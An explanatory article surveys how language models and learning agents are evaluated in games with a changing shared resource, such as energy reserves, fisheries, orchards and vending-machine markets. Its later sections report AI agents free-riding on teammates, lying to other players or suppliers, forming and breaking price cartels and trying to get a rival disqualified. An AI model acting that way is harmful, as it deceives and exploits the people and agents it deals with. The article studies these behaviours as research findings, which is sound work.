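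In every round, each household decides how much of its surplus to store, how much to give to the reserve, how much to request from it at night and how much demand to switch off. If requests exceed what the reserve holds, each household gets the same fraction of its request and buys the rest from the grid.

The reserve regrows each day like a fish population. With S kWh in it and a capacity of K, it gains

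rS(1 − S/K),

where r is the growth rate. Regrowth is zero when the reserve is empty or full and fastest at half capacity, where it equals rK/4. The reserve starts at 30 kWh, half of its capacity of 60. Heavy use and deep discharge gradually reduce the capacity.

The prompt tells each model to keep its own household supplied for as long as the run lasts. It explains that draining the reserve lowers its future capacity for everyone, but doesn't ask the model to cooperate. The models see the current state but no record of past choices, can't communicate, and aren't told that the run lasts 24 rounds.

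Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues varied the growth rate to create four levels of scarcity. They scored each run by its reserve gap, the average shortfall below the level of fastest regrowth:

gap = (1/T) Σₜ max(0, Mₜ − Sₜ)/Mₜ.

Mₜ is half of the reserve's current capacity, and Sₜ is what remains after the night's withdrawals. A gap of 0.5 could mean that the reserve stood at half of Mₜ throughout, or that it was empty for half of the rounds and healthy for the rest. The average gaps over ten runs were:

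| | Abundance | Demand equals fastest regrowth | Scarcity | Higher scarcity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth rate r | 0.917 | 0.733 | 0.667 | 0.611 |
| Fastest regrowth (kWh per round) | 13.75 | 11.00 | 10.00 | 9.17 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.132 | 0.394 |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 0.000 | 0.005 | 0.241 | 0.455 |
| Grok-4.3 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.355 | 0.576 |

In 29 of the 30 runs at the highest level of scarcity, the reserve was empty or nearly empty at the end of at least one night. The groups could have avoided this, because demand exceeds the fastest regrowth by only about 2 kWh per night and the four households can switch off 12 kWh between them. Once the reserve is empty, they are short 11 kWh every night.

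These runs make up 120 of the study's 180. Another 30 repeated the highest level of scarcity with more reasoning effort, which reduced Gemini's gap from 0.455 to 0.102 but made no significant difference for the other two models. The last 30 combined fast regrowth with higher demand, keeping the same ratio of demand to regrowth. The gaps were even larger, between 0.630 and 0.717, so slow regrowth doesn't explain the depletion.

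The reserve gap also misses some problems. A group that never touched the reserve and bought all its missing electricity from the grid would have a perfect score of 0. Damage to the reserve also lowers the level it is measured against. If the reserve closes at 15 kWh, the gap for that round is 0.5 at full capacity, but only 0.17 if capacity has fallen to 36 kWh. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues therefore report grid purchases, deep discharge and lost capacity separately. Models can rank differently on these measures. At the highest level of scarcity, Gemini's groups had a smaller gap than Grok's but bought more from the grid, 39.7 kWh per run compared with 28.4.

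### How patient should the players be?

A gap above zero shows that the reserve fell below its most productive level, but not that anyone acted against their own interest. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues computed two benchmarks to judge whether anyone did. In both, a household's cost is 1 for each kilowatt-hour it takes from the grid and ½ for each kilowatt-hour it switches off. In the first benchmark, a planner chooses one policy for all four households to minimise the group's total discounted cost. The gap under this policy is zero at all four levels of scarcity.

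In the second, each household minimises its own cost. The researchers searched for an approximate equilibrium by adding better replies to a set of candidate policies. Its gap depends heavily on the discount factor:

| Discount factor | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarcity | 0.356 | 0.211 | 0.042 | 0.008 | 0 | 0 |
| Higher scarcity | 0.582 | 0.440 | 0.326 | 0.038 | 0 | 0 |

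At 0.95, self-interested households preserve the reserve, so all three models look short-sighted. At 0.90, the benchmark households drain it, so Grok's gap of 0.576 looks like ordinary self-interest and the other two models look more restrained than the benchmark.

Such a small change in the discount factor matters because the reserve takes time to run out. If every household takes all it needs at the highest level of scarcity, the reserve runs dry on the 14th night. Rounds after that carry 49% of the total weight when the discount factor is 0.95, but only 23% when it is 0.90.

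Grok's close match with the 0.90 benchmark is weak evidence of how patient it is. The study's equations give the same gaps, 0.356 and 0.582, for households that store their whole surplus, switch nothing off and request whatever they still need each night. A household that cared only about tonight would have no reason to do otherwise. Grok's scores therefore fit a discount factor of 0 as well as one of 0.90. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues say that the comparison doesn't estimate an internal discount factor.

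There is also no correct discount factor to compare the models with, because the prompt doesn't say how long the run is likely to last. There is more reason to use the reserve quickly if about ten more rounds are likely than if twenty are. Announcing a probability of continuing, as Vespa and Wilson did, would remove much of this ambiguity.

The benchmark's result also depends on which policies it allows. Each benchmark household contributes, requests and switches off fixed fractions throughout the run, so one that switches nothing off while the reserve lasts must buy all its missing electricity from the grid once the reserve is gone. The models could adjust during the run. Grok's groups lacked about 11 kWh a night for roughly the last ten nights but bought only 28.4 kWh from the grid, so they must have switched off most of the difference. Being able to start switching off when the reserve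 runs out halves the loss from living without it, which makes draining it more attractive. If the benchmark households could do the same, they might drain the reserve even at discount factors at which they now preserve it.

A zero gap at 0.95 also doesn't rule out other equilibria in which the households drain the reserve, because the search returns only one.

### Why a run counts once

With four households, 24 rounds and ten runs, each model makes 960 decisions at each level of scarcity, but the decisions within a run are not independent. One large withdrawal lowers the reserve that all four households see the next day, which affects every later decision in the run. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues therefore calculate one gap per run and treat the ten runs as the sample.

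A standard formula shows how much difference this makes. If n decisions come in groups of m, and decisions within a group have a correlation of c, they carry about as much information about the average as

n/(1 + (m − 1)c)

independent decisions. With 96 decisions per run and a correlation of 0.5, 960 decisions are worth about 20. An analysis that counted all 960 would make the standard error look about seven times smaller than it is.

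Ten runs per condition can still be enough to detect a large effect. For each model, all ten gaps under scarcity were larger than all ten gaps when demand equalled the fastest regrowth. If scarcity made no difference, the chance of this result would be 1 in 184,756, because there are that many ways to split 20 runs into two groups of ten.

More runs would reduce only the uncertainty that comes from chance within a fixed set-up. Grok's gaps under scarcity had a standard deviation of 0.001, so a researcher would learn almost nothing from an eleventh run and might learn much more from rewording the prompt.

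### Measuring the dilemma

Many games have no action called "cooperate" or "defect". *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) describes Gathering, a video game in which two players walk around a grid and collect apples, which reappear after a while. Each player can also fire a beam, and two hits temporarily remove the other player. Firing earns nothing directly, but removing the other player leaves more apples for the shooter.

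Leibo and colleagues measured whether this game is a social dilemma instead of assuming it:

1. Choose a measure of behaviour, here how often a player fires while both players are in the game.
2. Train learning programs under different conditions. Plentiful apples and short removals produce peaceful policies, while scarce apples and long removals produce aggressive ones.
3. Label the peaceful policies C and the aggressive ones D.
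4. Play C against C, C against D and D against D many times in the environment under study. The average total rewards give a payoff table with the usual entries R, S, T and P.
5. Call the game a dilemma if R > P, R > S and 2R > T + S, and if there is greed (T > R), fear (P > S) or both.

The table depends on the starting state, so a game can be a dilemma from one state and not from another. The two-state game shows how much this matters. Let C be "always cooperate" and D "always defect", with a discount factor of 0.75:

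| | Start in Low | Start in High |
|---|---|---|
| R: both use C | 175 | 200 |
| T: D against C | 125 | 280 |
| S: C against D | 30 | 130 |
| P: both use D | 60 | 92.5 |

A single round is a prisoner's dilemma in both states. But when play starts in Low, the choice between these two policies is a stag hunt, because a lone defector keeps the game in the poorer state. When play starts in High, the payoffs are ordered as in chicken, although two cooperators together earn slightly less than a cooperator and a defector do (2R < T + S).

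The result also depends on which policies the researcher labels as defection. If D is instead "cooperate in Low, defect in High", the payoffs from Low become T = 235, R = 175, P = 138.6 and S = 122.5, ordered as in a prisoner's dilemma. A measured table therefore describes a choice between particular policies and omits any better policy that nobody trained.

Most of the Gathering tables that qualified as dilemmas were prisoner's dilemmas. Leibo and colleagues also studied Wolfpack, in which two wolves earn more if they are close together when one catches the prey. Wolfpack's tables included prisoner's dilemmas, stag hunts and games of chicken, depending on the settings.

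Even games with the same kind of payoff table differed in how hard each policy was to learn. Programs with larger neural networks were more aggressive in Gathering and more cooperative in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues say this is because aiming at a rival takes skill in Gathering, while hunting together takes skill in Wolfpack. A program may therefore score as peaceful in Gathering because it never learned to aim. Patience doesn't always favour cooperation either, since programs that discounted the future less defected more readily in both games. In Gathering, this is probably because removing a rival brings rewards only later.

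Later work in this tradition still measures behaviour as well as reward. In *Investigating the Impact of Subgraph Social Structure Preference on the Strategic Behavior*, Gao and Ventresca (2026) count how often players attack each other in one game and how often they clean a polluted water supply in another.

### Unfamiliar partners

Programs that train together can learn habits that work only with each other. Melting Pot, a set of test games introduced by Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, therefore pairs the programs under test with partners they have never met. The programs may practise in each environment as much as they like, but the partners appear only in the test. If m of the players are under test, their score is the average of their expected total rewards:

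score = (1/m) Σ E[Rᵢ], summed over the tested players.

When the tested programs are in the majority, the test mostly shows whether their way of cooperating still works with a few unfamiliar players present. When they are in the minority, it can show whether they adapt to the other players' conventions. A third type of test fills every position with copies of one program, which exposes programs that rely on a different kind of player to do part of the work.

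These tests revealed weaknesses that did not show in training scores. In a stag-hunt environment, some programs trained to maximise the group's reward did about as well among themselves as selfish programs did. With unfamiliar partners, their scores fell closer to those of random play, because they had learned only to cooperate and defectors could exploit them. But in Clean Up, where players must clean a river so that food can grow, only programs trained on the group's reward did significantly better than random play.

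The main score leaves out the partners' rewards, so a program can score well at their expense. Leibo and colleagues suggest also reporting the partners' average reward and how equally they share it. Partners usually earned more alongside programs trained on the group's reward.

Melting Pot scales scores so that the worst program in each test gets 0 and the best gets 1. The endpoints are supposed to be a program that acts at random and one trained selfishly on that test, but these are not always the worst and best possible. In *Melting Pot 2.0*, an expanded version with more than 250 tests, Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022) describe how this scaling can mislead. In a game called Coins, random play earned a large negative reward, so every trained program scored high although none had learned to cooperate. For example, if random play earns −90 and the best program earns 10, a program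 that earns 0 scores 0.9. In one cooking test, the random program beat all the others because it stayed out of its competent partners' way.

A high score across many tests doesn't necessarily show that an agent is cooperative. In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) analysed a Melting Pot contest with 23 teams and 51 tests that the entrants had not seen. Each test had labels for the social abilities it required, such as reciprocity or following a convention. The researchers estimated how well each entry did on tests that required a given ability and on tests that didn't.

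The top entries outperformed the others mainly on tests that did not require the labelled abilities, and some lower-scoring entries were better at reciprocity and following conventions. The winning team had written fixed rules for particular environments. The estimates for individual abilities are less certain, because some labels applied to only a few tests and the researchers kept only labels associated with lower scores.

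Evaluators can also vary the mixture of players. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) has language models write strategies under selfish or collective instructions, then measures the group's welfare for every mixture of the two kinds of strategy. The results show how quickly welfare falls as the share of selfish strategies rises, which an average over all mixtures would hide.

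### Starting in chosen states

In the energy study, all three models had a gap of zero, a perfect score, when energy was abundant. This doesn't show restraint, because households that take everything they need also get a perfect score when the reserve starts at 30 kWh and regrows faster than they use it. *The Social and Ecological Determinants of Common Pool Resource Sustainability* makes a similar point with a different game, in which there is no dilemma if the resource regrows fast enough, because players then preserve it in equilibrium.

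A lower starting level would separate careful households from greedy ones. If the group takes 11 kWh every night, the reserve holds steady when

0.917 × S(1 − S/60) = 11,

which has the solutions S ≈ 16.6 and S ≈ 43.4. From any level between them, the reserve grows towards 43.4. Below 16.6, it shrinks until nothing is left. Suppose a run begins with 15 kWh in the reserve and nothing in the households' own batteries. Households that take all they need will empty the reserve on the sixth night, even under abundance. Households that cut back for the first few nights will get it past 16.6, after which they can safely take all they need.

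A researcher can test a model that sees only the current state without running the game. The prompt contains everything the model knows about the game, so the researcher can fill in any reserve level, ask for a decision many times, and plot the amount requested against the level. The plot would show whether the model requests less as the reserve falls, and at what level it starts to do so. Pal and colleagues did much the same for the prisoner's dilemma when they described each possible outcome of the previous round.

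Researchers need a different approach for players who remember earlier rounds, because the right response to the same low reserve may be patience after a drought but punishment after a theft. If the researcher just sets the reserve to 15 kWh, the players don't know whether a drought or a theft caused it. To stage a theft, the researcher can program a partner to take too much in full view of the players. In a matching run, the partner takes its normal share and a drought lowers the reserve to the same level, so any difference in the players' response comes from the history rather than the current state.

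## How do language models behave in games with a changing state?

Several tests of language models in games with a changing state build on GovSim, a simulated fishery. Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, had five copies of a model share a lake that can hold 100 tons of fish. A run lasts up to 12 months, and each month goes as follows:

1. Each fisher privately chooses a catch.
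2. Everyone sees all five catches and can discuss them in ordinary language.
3. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tons. If the stock falls below 5 tons, nobody can catch anything again.

When the lake is full, the group can take 50 tons a month, or 10 tons each, without shrinking the stock. If the fishers do this for 11 months and empty the lake in the twelfth, each catches 130 tons in total. If they empty it in the first month, each catches 20.

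Piatti and colleagues told the same game as two other stories, one about shepherds on a shared pasture and one about factory owners who pollute a river. The instructions encouraged neither cooperation nor greed. Each model played each story five times, and these models survived at least once:

| Model | Runs that lasted all 12 months | Average months survived |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 9.3 |
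| Claude 3 Opus | 46.7% | 6.9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40.0% | 6.6 |
| Qwen-110B | 20.0% | 4.5 |
| GPT-4 | 6.7% | 3.9 |

Eight others, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B, averaged less than two months and never survived. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

The models did better as fishers than as shepherds or factory owners, although the arithmetic is the same in all three roles. Piatti and colleagues suggest the fishery is easier because it has only one quantity to track, whereas a shepherd has to work out how sheep affect grass.

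### Calculation and conversation

To find out why so many groups failed, Piatti and colleagues added a sentence to each model's memory stating that if everyone took more than a certain amount, the resource would shrink the following month. The idea comes from moral philosophy, where an action can be judged by what would happen if everybody did it. With this sentence, groups survived four months longer on average, and each member collected 29 more units.

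However, the sentence both raises the moral question and gives the model the sustainable limit, which it would otherwise have to calculate. To separate the two effects, a researcher could give one group only the limit and another only the question.

Piatti and colleagues also tested four component skills, with 150 problems for each. They then calculated R², the share of the differences in survival time between models that each skill could account for:

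| Skill | R² |
|---|---|
| Understanding the rules and doing simple reasoning | 0.69 |
| Choosing a sustainable amount when deciding alone | 0.92 |
| Calculating the limit when told that everyone takes the same amount | 0.76 |
| Calculating the limit after estimating what others will take | 0.82 |

These correlations don't show that any one skill prevents collapse, because newer and larger models tend to be better at all four skills and at many other things. Surprisingly, even the best models in the second test chose a sustainable amount at most 30% of the time when they decided alone. GPT-4o's groups survived more often than that, which suggests that discussion made up for some poor individual decisions.

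Four of the better models overused the resource by about 22% more when they couldn't talk, which supports this. When they could talk, most conversations ended in an agreed limit at or below the sustainable one. Some models were too cautious. GPT-4 Turbo, for example, tended to argue for catches well below what the lake could support.

### The same models with and without a state

GovSim has no version with a fixed payoff table, so it can't show how much the changing stock itself affects play. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, by Willis and colleagues, compares two games without a state and one with a state, using the same three models and the same instructions. All three games last 20 rounds, and n players choose between cooperating and defecting:

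- **Public goods:** each player has 1 point to keep or contribute. The game doubles the contributions and shares them equally among all players.
- **Collective risk:** everyone gets 2 points if at least half of the players contribute, and those who don't contribute keep 1 extra point.
- **Common pool:** the players harvest a stock S that starts at its capacity of 4n. A cooperator takes S/(2n) and a defector takes S/n.

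In the pool game, if S′ remains after the harvest, the next stock is

S′ + 2S′(1 − S′/4n), up to a maximum of 4n.

Suppose everyone cooperates from a full pool. Each player takes 2, and 2n remains. This grows by 2 × 2n × ½ = 2n, which refills the pool. The best plan for the group is to do this for 19 rounds and then have everyone defect in the last round, when each player gets 4. The total is 19 × 2n + 4n = 42n. If everyone defects in the first round, they take the whole pool of 4n and get nothing afterwards. The best plan therefore yields 10.5 times as much as defecting at the start.

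With r rounds, the ratio is (r + 1)/2, so it grows with the length of the game. In the public goods game, universal cooperation yields 2 per round and universal defection yields 1, so the ratio is 2 however long the game lasts. In a repeated game with a fixed payoff table, the loss from a bad first round cannot grow in this way, because the players can always do better in the second.

Willis and colleagues asked each model to describe a strategy in words and then turn it into a program, rather than choose round by round. Half of the prompts used words such as "selfish" or "opportunistic", and the other half used words such as "altruistic" or "collective". This produced 9,216 programs, 512 for each combination of model, attitude and game.

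To compare them, the researchers ran every program against every possible record of the other players' choices in a four-player game of seven rounds. They then measured how far apart the average selfish and average collective programs were. In the table, 1 means that this gap equals the typical distance between a program and the average for its own prompt type:

| Model | Public goods | Collective risk | Common pool |
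|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.9 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.4 |

Selfish and collective prompts are much harder to tell apart in the pool game for Claude and Gemini, and somewhat harder for GPT. In the public goods game, Claude's collective programs cooperated 68% of the time and its selfish programs 8%. In the pool game, the collective rate fell to 51% and the selfish rate rose to 28%.

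A likely reason is that the pool programs mostly responded to the stock rather than to what the other players did. Willis and colleagues infer this from reading some of the programs. It fits their finding that the pool programs varied along fewer dimensions, even though they could also use the stock level. Both kinds of player have some reason to spare a shrinking stock, since they will need it later.

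A program whose choices depend only on the stock is using a Markov strategy. Most people in Vespa and Wilson's two-state game did not use one. But those people could see what their partner had done, whereas the programs received only the number of players who had cooperated in the last round, so they could not have singled out a defector.

### Larger groups

In the pool game, as in Geng and colleagues' public goods game, selfish players have less reason to cooperate in larger groups. Suppose everyone cooperates, except that one player defects once in an early round. The defector gains 2, but then loses a total of about 0.7 in a group of 4 and 0.03 in a group of 64 over the several rounds the stock takes to recover.

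Willis and colleagues simulated what could happen if users copied whatever seemed to work for others. Each of 512 users had a model and an attitude, and after every generation of games could copy those of a randomly chosen peer, by much the same rule as in Hilbe and colleagues' simulations. The next table gives average welfare at the end of 2,000 generations, where 0% is the lowest total the game allows and 100% the highest:

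| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% |
| Common pool | 91% | 15% |

In the pool game, 91% corresponds to about 39 points per player and 15% to about 10.

Despite the high figure for small groups, selfish users made up 44% of the population there. Nearly all of them used Gemini, whose programs preserved the pool well in groups of 4 whatever the prompt. In groups of 64, selfish users made up 81% of the population. When every player in a group of 64 used one of Gemini's collective programs, the group reached only half of the possible welfare, while Claude's and GPT's collective programs did well among themselves in groups of every size.

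Welfare fell as groups grew in all three games, so an experimenter could have found the effect of group size with a fixed payoff table. But welfare fell most in the pool game, where small groups came closer to the maximum than one would have guessed from the other two games.

### Rules that players have to discover

In GovSim and the pool game, the models can read how the resource regrows. In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) hid part of the regrowth rule from eight models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. Five agents move around a grid, see only their surroundings and can't communicate. Each agent is told in its prompt that only the apples it eats count towards its score.

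One game, OpenCleanup, is a version of Clean Up, in which apples grow only if somebody cleans the river. Cleaning now requires tools, which an agent makes by picking up two parts in the right order. Seven of the 16 possible pairs work, and the agents have to find out which. In the other game, OpenHarvest, a tree regrows an eaten apple only while other apples hang nearby. The agents know this, but they don't know how an apple's colour and ripeness affect its value and regrowth rate.

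Each episode consists of five trials of up to 400 steps with the same map and rules, and agents keep short notes from one trial to the next. Every model played three episodes of each game in teams of five copies of itself.

Most teams earned more in the second trial than in the first, so they were learning something useful. They also learned to leave the work to others. Guo and colleagues measured this with an effective number of cleaners,

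1/Σsᵢ²,

where sᵢ is agent i's share of the team's cleaning. If five agents clean equally, the number is 5. If one does 60% and the other four do 10% each, it is 2.5. It fell over the trials for every model but the small Qwen3.5-4B, which seems to have been slow to work out the tools.

A team may have fewer cleaners because it has specialised. The results for Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemma 4 fit this explanation, because their teams' total cleaning and scores stayed high. Teams of GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B cleaned and earned less in later trials. One GPT-6 Sol agent, which wrote "Let them clean while I harvest" about its teammates, ate 10 apples in the first trial and 15 in the second without clearing any waste.

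The agent's record supported that conclusion because the agent saw its apples but could not see how many would have grown with another cleaner. Experience can therefore make players worse at this kind of game. The same could happen in a public goods game with a fixed payoff table if players saw only their own payoffs.

In OpenHarvest, every team stripped the orchard bare before the trial ended. Doing so just before step 400 would do no harm, but the GPT and open-weight models did it early and didn't improve with practice. Claude Opus 5.5 worked out that it should let apples regrow, and its orchards lasted much longer. They lasted longest in the second trial. From the third trial on, nearly all its agents had noted that waiting didn't help because other agents took the apples first. Those other agents were copies of the same model, so each agent was adapting to impatience that its own team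 had produced.

Each game had only three episodes, so small differences between models are weak evidence that the models behave differently. The depletion of the orchard is a more reliable finding because it happened to every team.

Researchers can also tell players something false about the transition rule. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026) told models that using green energy would replenish a shared biosphere, when it only slowed the depletion. The models also built armies and attacked each other. They depleted the biosphere less when they could see how much was left, and also when they had a record of whether their neighbours had kept to their announced plans. A repeated game has no regrowth rule, so it can't test whether players notice that the environment doesn't behave as described.

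### Partners who do not hold back

Piatti and colleagues also tested how groups of GPT-4o agents coped with a newcomer, adding one to four fishers who had had three months to settle on a catch. The newcomer's instructions were to maximise its own profit and ignore everyone else's welfare. Survival fell from 53.3% to 33.3%, and each member's average catch fell from 66 to 35. In at least one run, the group persuaded the newcomer to take less.

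Guo and colleagues put one agent from each of five models in the same game. In OpenCleanup, Claude Opus 5.5 kept cleaning while DeepSeek and Qwen almost stopped. Claude's share of the cleaning grew over the trials, and its score dropped far below its score when playing with copies of itself. The mixed team still collected more apples than any single-model team except Claude's.

In the orchard, the same model stopped leaving apples to regrow. It wrote in its notes that the apples it had spared mostly went to others. The mixed team stripped the trees as quickly as teams made up of the other models.

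The two transition rules explain much of the difference. One hard-working cleaner can keep a river clean enough for apples to grow, just as one cooperator could keep the game in High under Vespa and Wilson's original rule. An orchard dies if only one of its five harvesters shows restraint, just as the game left High under the stricter rule if only one player cooperated. Measuring Claude's cooperativeness in only the river game or only the orchard game would have been misleading.

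*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) tests what happens when one player has more power than the rest. Four agents share a pool of $120. Each can take up to $30 per round, and whatever is left doubles, up to $120. If less than $12 remains, the pool is gone. A player's payoff is a third of what that player takes plus a quarter of what everyone leaves behind.

Borah compared a game among equals with three others. A boss has the same limit as the workers but sees their choices first. A king also moves last and may take everything that remains. In the last version, the king can also lie to the peasants about the size of the pool. The table gives the share of runs, out of five per cell, in which the pool lasted 12 rounds:

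| Model | Equals | Boss | King | King who can lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A greedy king with any foresight would have preserved the pools, so greed alone does not explain why they were emptied. Suppose three peasants take $15 each, which leaves $75. A king who takes it all gets 75/3 = $25, and the game ends. A king who takes $15 gets 15/3 + 60/4 = $20, and the remaining $60 doubles to refill the pool. Taking everything therefore gains the king $5 once but loses it $20 in each later round, if the peasants keep taking $15 each.

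The king earns the most by waiting until the last round to take from the pool. GPT-4o and o3 did roughly this in runs where the pool survived, taking little early on and a large share at the end. GPT-4o-mini's kings took 96% of what the peasants left, and the pool lasted only one round. A fixed payoff table can give one player more power than another, but that player can't use it to destroy their own future income.

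Among the surviving groups in Borah's study, a higher efficiency score does not always mean higher earnings. Groups also earn from money left in the pool, so a group earns $120 per round if nobody takes anything and $80 if it takes the sustainable $60, but the efficiency score rewards taking $60. Among equals, GPT-5's groups had a perfect efficiency score of 1 and earned $925, while GPT-4o's groups scored 0.81 and earned $1,052.

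### Laws that the models write themselves

Real fishing communities often protect their stock by making rules. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, let models do the same in a version of GovSim. After each harvest, the five agents could propose laws as short computer programs. A checker ran each proposal on a copy of the game and showed the agents its effects. The agents then voted, and any law with a majority took effect in all later rounds. Laws could cap catches, fine or expel agents, or move fish between accounts.

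Each agent needs 7 units of fish per round, or 35 for the group. An agent that can't cover this from its catch and savings starves and leaves the game for good. Rehm ran three fisheries that differ in how far the lake's capacity declines, with eight models and five runs per model. A run counts as a success if it lasts 12 rounds and nobody starves:

| Fishery | Sustainable catch at the end | Success without laws | Success with laws |
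|---|---|---|---|
| Abundance | 50 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| No slack | 32.5 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Fatal scarcity | 28 | 0% | 2.5% |

Self-government raised the success rate by 22.5 percentage points under abundance. Runs were paired by model and random seed. Only the self-governing group succeeded in 12 of the 40 pairs, and only the other group succeeded in 3. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 3.5% of the time. That figure rises to 21% after correcting for the six comparisons of this kind that Rehm made, so the benefit is plausible but far from established.

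In Rehm's lake game, laws made no significant difference under fatal scarcity. The households in Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' study likewise managed an energy reserve well only while it was plentiful, but they could have saved it by switching off some demand. Restraint isn't enough in Rehm's game, because the lake ends up supporting a catch of 28, which feeds exactly four agents. A group without savings therefore has to lose a member or let somebody starve. Rehm doesn't count an expelled member as starving, so a "successful" group may be smaller than it was at the start.

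The agents sometimes proposed expelling a member. Across all three fisheries, the checker's preview named a victim for 16.9% of proposed laws, but only 1.6% of those laws passed. Rehm then asked the models to vote on different versions of a law from one of the games. When the preview named the member who would have to leave immediately, 8% of votes were in favour. When the same removal would happen only in a future crisis, so that the preview showed no victim, 55% were in favour. Giving voters the full program didn't eliminate the difference.

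Rehm concludes that voting, rather than a lack of proposals, was the bottleneck. Another of his experiments suggests that it wasn't the only one. When a single agent could enact laws without a vote, every expulsion went through, but the success rate under fatal scarcity rose only to 15%, and the increase wasn't statistically significant. Two other changes worked better:

- With extended reasoning, 11 of 40 groups succeeded, all of them by reducing their membership.
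- With 100 units in a common treasury at the start, 11 of 40 succeeded as well, and 10 of those kept all five members by sharing out the reserve.

The two changes succeed equally often but affect the members very differently, so anyone comparing models on survival alone would miss what the groups did to survive.

Timing may explain why expulsion without a vote helped so little. All seven groups that first removed somebody in the opening three rounds succeeded, compared with one of the six that waited until the seventh round or later. The sample is small, and groups that act early may be better run in other ways. But the pattern makes sense in a game with a stock, where a rule that would have saved the lake in one month may be useless a few months later. With a fixed payoff table, a good rule gives the same payoff per round whenever the players adopt it.

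### Rival businesses

Some newer tests have a state with far more parts than a fish stock. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs a simulated vending machine for a year and is scored by its final bank balance. The model starts with $500, finds suppliers, orders goods and sets prices, so cash and stock carry over from day to day. In Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can email each other.

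Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 played in the Arena games of July 2026. According to Inc. Russia, Sol proposed that nobody should sell water, which cost them $1.50 a bottle, for less than $2.15. The others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its price to $2.14. Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight, so it matched Sol's price the next day. Sol then complained to the simulated management and asked for Opus to be fined or disqualified.

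Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, Sol two and Kimi one. These counts don't account for how many agreements each model made, and a model that proposes many deals has more to break. The models also knew they were in a simulation.

Results for newer models are quite different. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 5 proposed or joined a price cartel in all six of its Arena games. Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about thirty times but never took part. Opus 5.5 still lied to suppliers, for example by claiming to have paid lower prices elsewhere. The two versions faced different rivals, which could account for some of the change, but Opus 5.5 clearly had opportunities to collude.

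GPT-6 Sol won three of the four games among the newer models and finished with an average of $10,530, compared with $8,094 for Opus 5.5 and $7,930 for Grok 4.7.

The most striking behaviour in these games, proposing a cartel or cheating on one, doesn't depend on a changing state. Suppose three sellers split the market for water equally at $2.15. One who charges $2.14 earns a cent less per bottle and may sell three times as many. If demand is the same every day, this is a repeated social dilemma, and a small payoff table would be enough to test for either behaviour. The cash and stock that carry over make the Arena a test of running a business as well, but the final balance doesn't separate these abilities. A low balance could come from honest pricing, a badly timed order or a lost price war.

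## Does a poor outcome show selfishness, short-sightedness or misunderstanding?

The main objection to adding a state to a game is that the game then tests several abilities at once. To do well in a fishery game, players have to understand the regrowth rule, calculate a sustainable catch, plan ahead and be willing to hold back. A group may empty the lake because its members failed at any one of these, and only the last involves selfishness.

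People also do badly in such games when they have nobody to compete with. In the experiment in *Not Only the Tragedy of the Commons*, 83 people, most of them from Norway's fisheries sector, each managed a simulated fish stock that nobody else could fish. On average, they still built up 60% too much fishing capacity and reduced the stock to 15% below its optimal level. If a group had produced the same result, an observer might have blamed greed. But a 15% shortfall is far from a collapse, so the experiment doesn't show that misjudgement alone can cause one.

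### Five types of player

In the two-state prisoner's dilemma, joint cooperation moves the game from Low to High, and joint defection moves it back. This game shows which explanations we can tell apart by observing ordinary play. The table gives the predicted play of five types when the discount factor is 0.75 and each type is paired with a copy of itself. The predictions assume that patient players expect their partner to cooperate in Low.

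| Type of player | In Low | In High | What an observer sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish and short-sighted | Defects | Defects | Defection in Low throughout |
| Selfish and patient | Cooperates | Defects | Alternation between Low and High |
| Conditional cooperator | Cooperates first, then copies the partner's last move | Copies the partner's last move | Cooperation throughout |
| Unconditional cooperator | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperation throughout |
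| Selfish and patient, but believes the state never changes | Cooperates while the partner does | Defects | Alternation between Low and High |

The mistaken player in the last row behaves like the patient player who understands the game. If Low lasted for ever, patient players could sustain cooperation there by threatening to punish defection, because 0.75 is above the threshold of 5/13. If High lasted for ever, they would defect, because the threshold would be (280 − 200)/(280 − 190), or about 0.89. The first move to High would prove the player's belief wrong, but the player might then conclude that chance moves the state. Under the chance rule that Vespa and Wilson tested, it is also an equilibrium to cooperate in Low under threat of punishment and defect in High.

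People also cooperate in Low and defect in High when the state is fixed. In Vespa and Wilson's runs without transitions, about two thirds of the strategies they estimated for Low were attempts at joint cooperation, while cooperation in High was much rarer. This pattern is therefore weak evidence that a player took the transition rule into account.

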